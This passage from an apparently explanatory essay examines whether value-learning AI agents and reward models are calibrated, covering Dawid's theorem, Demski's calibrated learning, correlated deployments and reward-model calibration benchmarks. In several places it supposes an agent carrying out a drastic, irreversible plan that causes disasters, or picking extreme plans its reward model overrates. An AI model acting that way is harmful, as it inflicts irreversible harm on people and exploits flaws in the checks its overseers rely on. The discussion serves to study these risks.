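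Five disasters in 20 trials would not suggest that the true risk was 50%, though. The probability of exactly five is 3.2% if the risk is 10% and 1.5% if it is 50%. A risk of 25% fits much better, with a probability of 20%. The test would often miss smaller errors. If the true risk were 20%, five or more disasters would occur only 37% of the time. A true risk of 12% is enough to favour plan B, but designers would need about 1,500 independent trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

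Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect to pass such tests. The forecaster makes one forecast a day and learns each result before making the next. Someone else picks the test days, using only information available before each day's result. They might pick days when the forecast chance of rain was near 30%, or days after a rainy day. The forecaster must be certain that, as the number of test days grows, the share with rain will approach the average forecast for those days.

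A simpler case shows why. Each day, the forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's high is equally likely to exceed or not. Even knowing all the earlier results, he sees each day as a fair coin toss. If 80 of the first 100 days are hotter than he named, he must treat this as a fluke that had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, and still regard the next day as an even bet. He has to "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", however strong the evidence against him.

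This result made Dawid doubt that coherence is always the right standard. He thought a forecaster with such a record should revise or replace his prior, even though doing so is incoherent and might not improve his forecasts. In a published comment, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a very weak requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

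Dawid saw no such dilemma for a statistical system that people have built, such as a medical diagnosis program. Its users never thought it infallible, so they can modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. Designers can treat a value-learning agent the same way, even though a coherent agent reviewing its own forecasts would have to attribute a run of disasters to bad luck.

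The theorem is about what forecasters expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Dawid adds that the forecasts will actually become calibrated if the forecaster's model includes the true process and his prior does not rule it out. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski stresses that Bayesian updating gives no such guarantee when the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities, that people object to 5% of its plans or to 10%, when they actually object to 30%. The evidence will make it more and more confident in 10%, but it will never forecast a higher rate, however many objections it records. Oakes (1985), replying to Dawid, showed that for any forecaster, some weather process would make him miscalibrated. For example, it might rain on 60% of the days to which he gives a 10% chance.

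Demski therefore wants calibration as a separate requirement, meaning that no one should be able to systematically correct the agent's estimates up or down based on their size. If plans that the agent values at 40 bring 25 on average, the agent fails this requirement, because anyone who knows this can correct its next forecast of 40 to 25. He thinks that calibrated learning deals with regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian learning does. He also notes that a method can be well calibrated without a satisfying Bayesian treatment. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, has good calibration properties but no such treatment so far.

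### Many deployments, one set of values

Twenty deployments of the agent may not be twenty independent trials. If the agents share a prior and serve the same people, the same U* applies to all of them. Suppose each carries out its own version of plan A in a different region. Then either all twenty cause disasters or none does, so the two disasters that would match the stated 10% risk can't occur. By the agents' own weights, the chance of twenty disasters is 10% and the chance of none is 90%.

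Even an agent with a sound prior would not expect to look calibrated on this record. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider forecasters who do not learn the results as they go. When events are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability, these forecasters expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. The twenty disasters are exchangeable but completely dependent on one another.

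If designers began with a 20% doubt about the method, twenty disasters would raise it to 56%, the same as a single disaster would. Twenty successes would lower it only to 12%. If the designers mistook the successes for independent trials, they would calculate a remaining doubt of about two in a million, so a long safety record could reassure them far more than it should.

Agents that serve people with different values come closer to being separate trials. Suppose the designers use the same method to build agents for two groups whose values are unrelated. After a disaster in the first group, their estimate of the risk in the second should rise from 18% to about 32%, because the disaster makes it more likely that the method is bad. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never regard any two events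 as independent. Here that dependence is useful because it lets the designers apply what they learn from one group to another. But all humans have much in common, so the values of real groups are not fully independent either.

A large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to record it, in which case people could learn only from the plans that went well. Plan A would leave people alive to learn from it, but almost no wild land on which to apply the lesson. After a single irreversible disaster, reviewers may learn more from examining how the designers arrived at the weight of 0.1, and whether others with the same evidence would have chosen a higher one, than from studying the result.

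### Checks before the agent acts

Designers can test the agent in advance by training it on some of the choices people have made and checking its predictions against the rest. They can also use tasks where they know the true objective. *SWE-RM* (2025), for example, studies a reward model that scores attempts at programming tasks, and compares the model's confidence in each attempt with a verdict of good or bad.

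Researchers usually measure miscalibration as expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar probabilities, compare the average probability in each group with the share of predictions that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model makes 800 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 200 with 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

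Recent reward models do fairly well on this measure. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of adding uncertainty estimates to reward models. The researchers trained models on about 62,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and tested them on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. With base models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, all the methods had calibration errors below 10 percentage points. The methods also gave upper and lower bounds for each probability, with errors below 1 percentage point. These results are somewhat flattering, because the researchers first selected settings that gave good calibration on other data.

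Training can greatly improve calibration and accuracy. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the baseline, a general language model, had a calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench and chose the better answer 69.6% of the time. One trained reward model had a calibration error of 10.6% and an accuracy of 81.0%, and another had an error of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%.

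Accuracy and calibration do not always improve together. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between them in reward models that had to pick the best of four answers. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise requirements. They suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in these tasks because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong. A low calibration error can also be uninformative. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model that ignores its input and always predicts the average success rate in the data has a calibration error of zero.

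These tests also measure something narrower than a prior over values. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and it can be right about every pair while being wrong about how common each full ranking is. Thies and colleagues give an example with three items, where all six rankings are equally common. A model gives a probability of one third to one ranking, one third to its exact reverse, and one twelfth to each of the other four. It correctly predicts an even split on every pair, but it gives the two opposite rankings twice their true probability.

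Such comparisons also do not directly test how much better one option is than another. An agent could be perfectly calibrated in its 90% confidence that plan A is better than plan B and still choose wrongly because it underestimated the harm that plan A would do under U3.

### Plans unlike any in the data

An average over mostly ordinary cases can hide large errors about extreme ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 held-out comparisons involve drastic, irreversible plans, and the model's probabilities for those ten are off by 90 percentage points. Those errors would add at most 0.09 percentage points to its overall calibration error. An agent that searches for the highest score might choose from such plans, and the optimizer's curse makes it more likely to pick one that the model overrates.

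Dawid describes a similar problem with the weather. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster wrongly assumes that each day is independent of the last. His forecasts will settle at about 30%, and he will look well calibrated over all days. But if rain comes in spells, it may fall on 60% of the days that follow a rainy day, and testing only those days would expose the error. Similarly, designers could separately test the plans the agent scores highest.

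They could do this without carrying out the plans, by describing them to people and asking for their opinions. However, opinions of a world that nobody has experienced are partly guesses about what people would value in it. The calibration studies do not fill this gap, because Thies and colleagues assume that all cases come independently from the same distribution, which would no longer hold once an agent started seeking out unusual options, and *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out tests in which a language model trains against the reward model.

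Calibrated learning has the same weakness. Demski points out that it guarantees only that estimates become accurate eventually, or at some rate, so extreme values that the agent has rarely encountered remain a concern. The *AISC team report* adds that an agent may have no reliable way to update its beliefs about values after deployment, in which case its behaviour depends heavily on how its designers specified the prior.

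More testing before deployment may not help with plan A either. Any test whose results would differ between U1 and U3 is evidence about which is true, and the agent in the running example has already used all the evidence it could get. Designers can check whether their method gave sensible weights on other questions, but they would have to assume it works equally well on this one.
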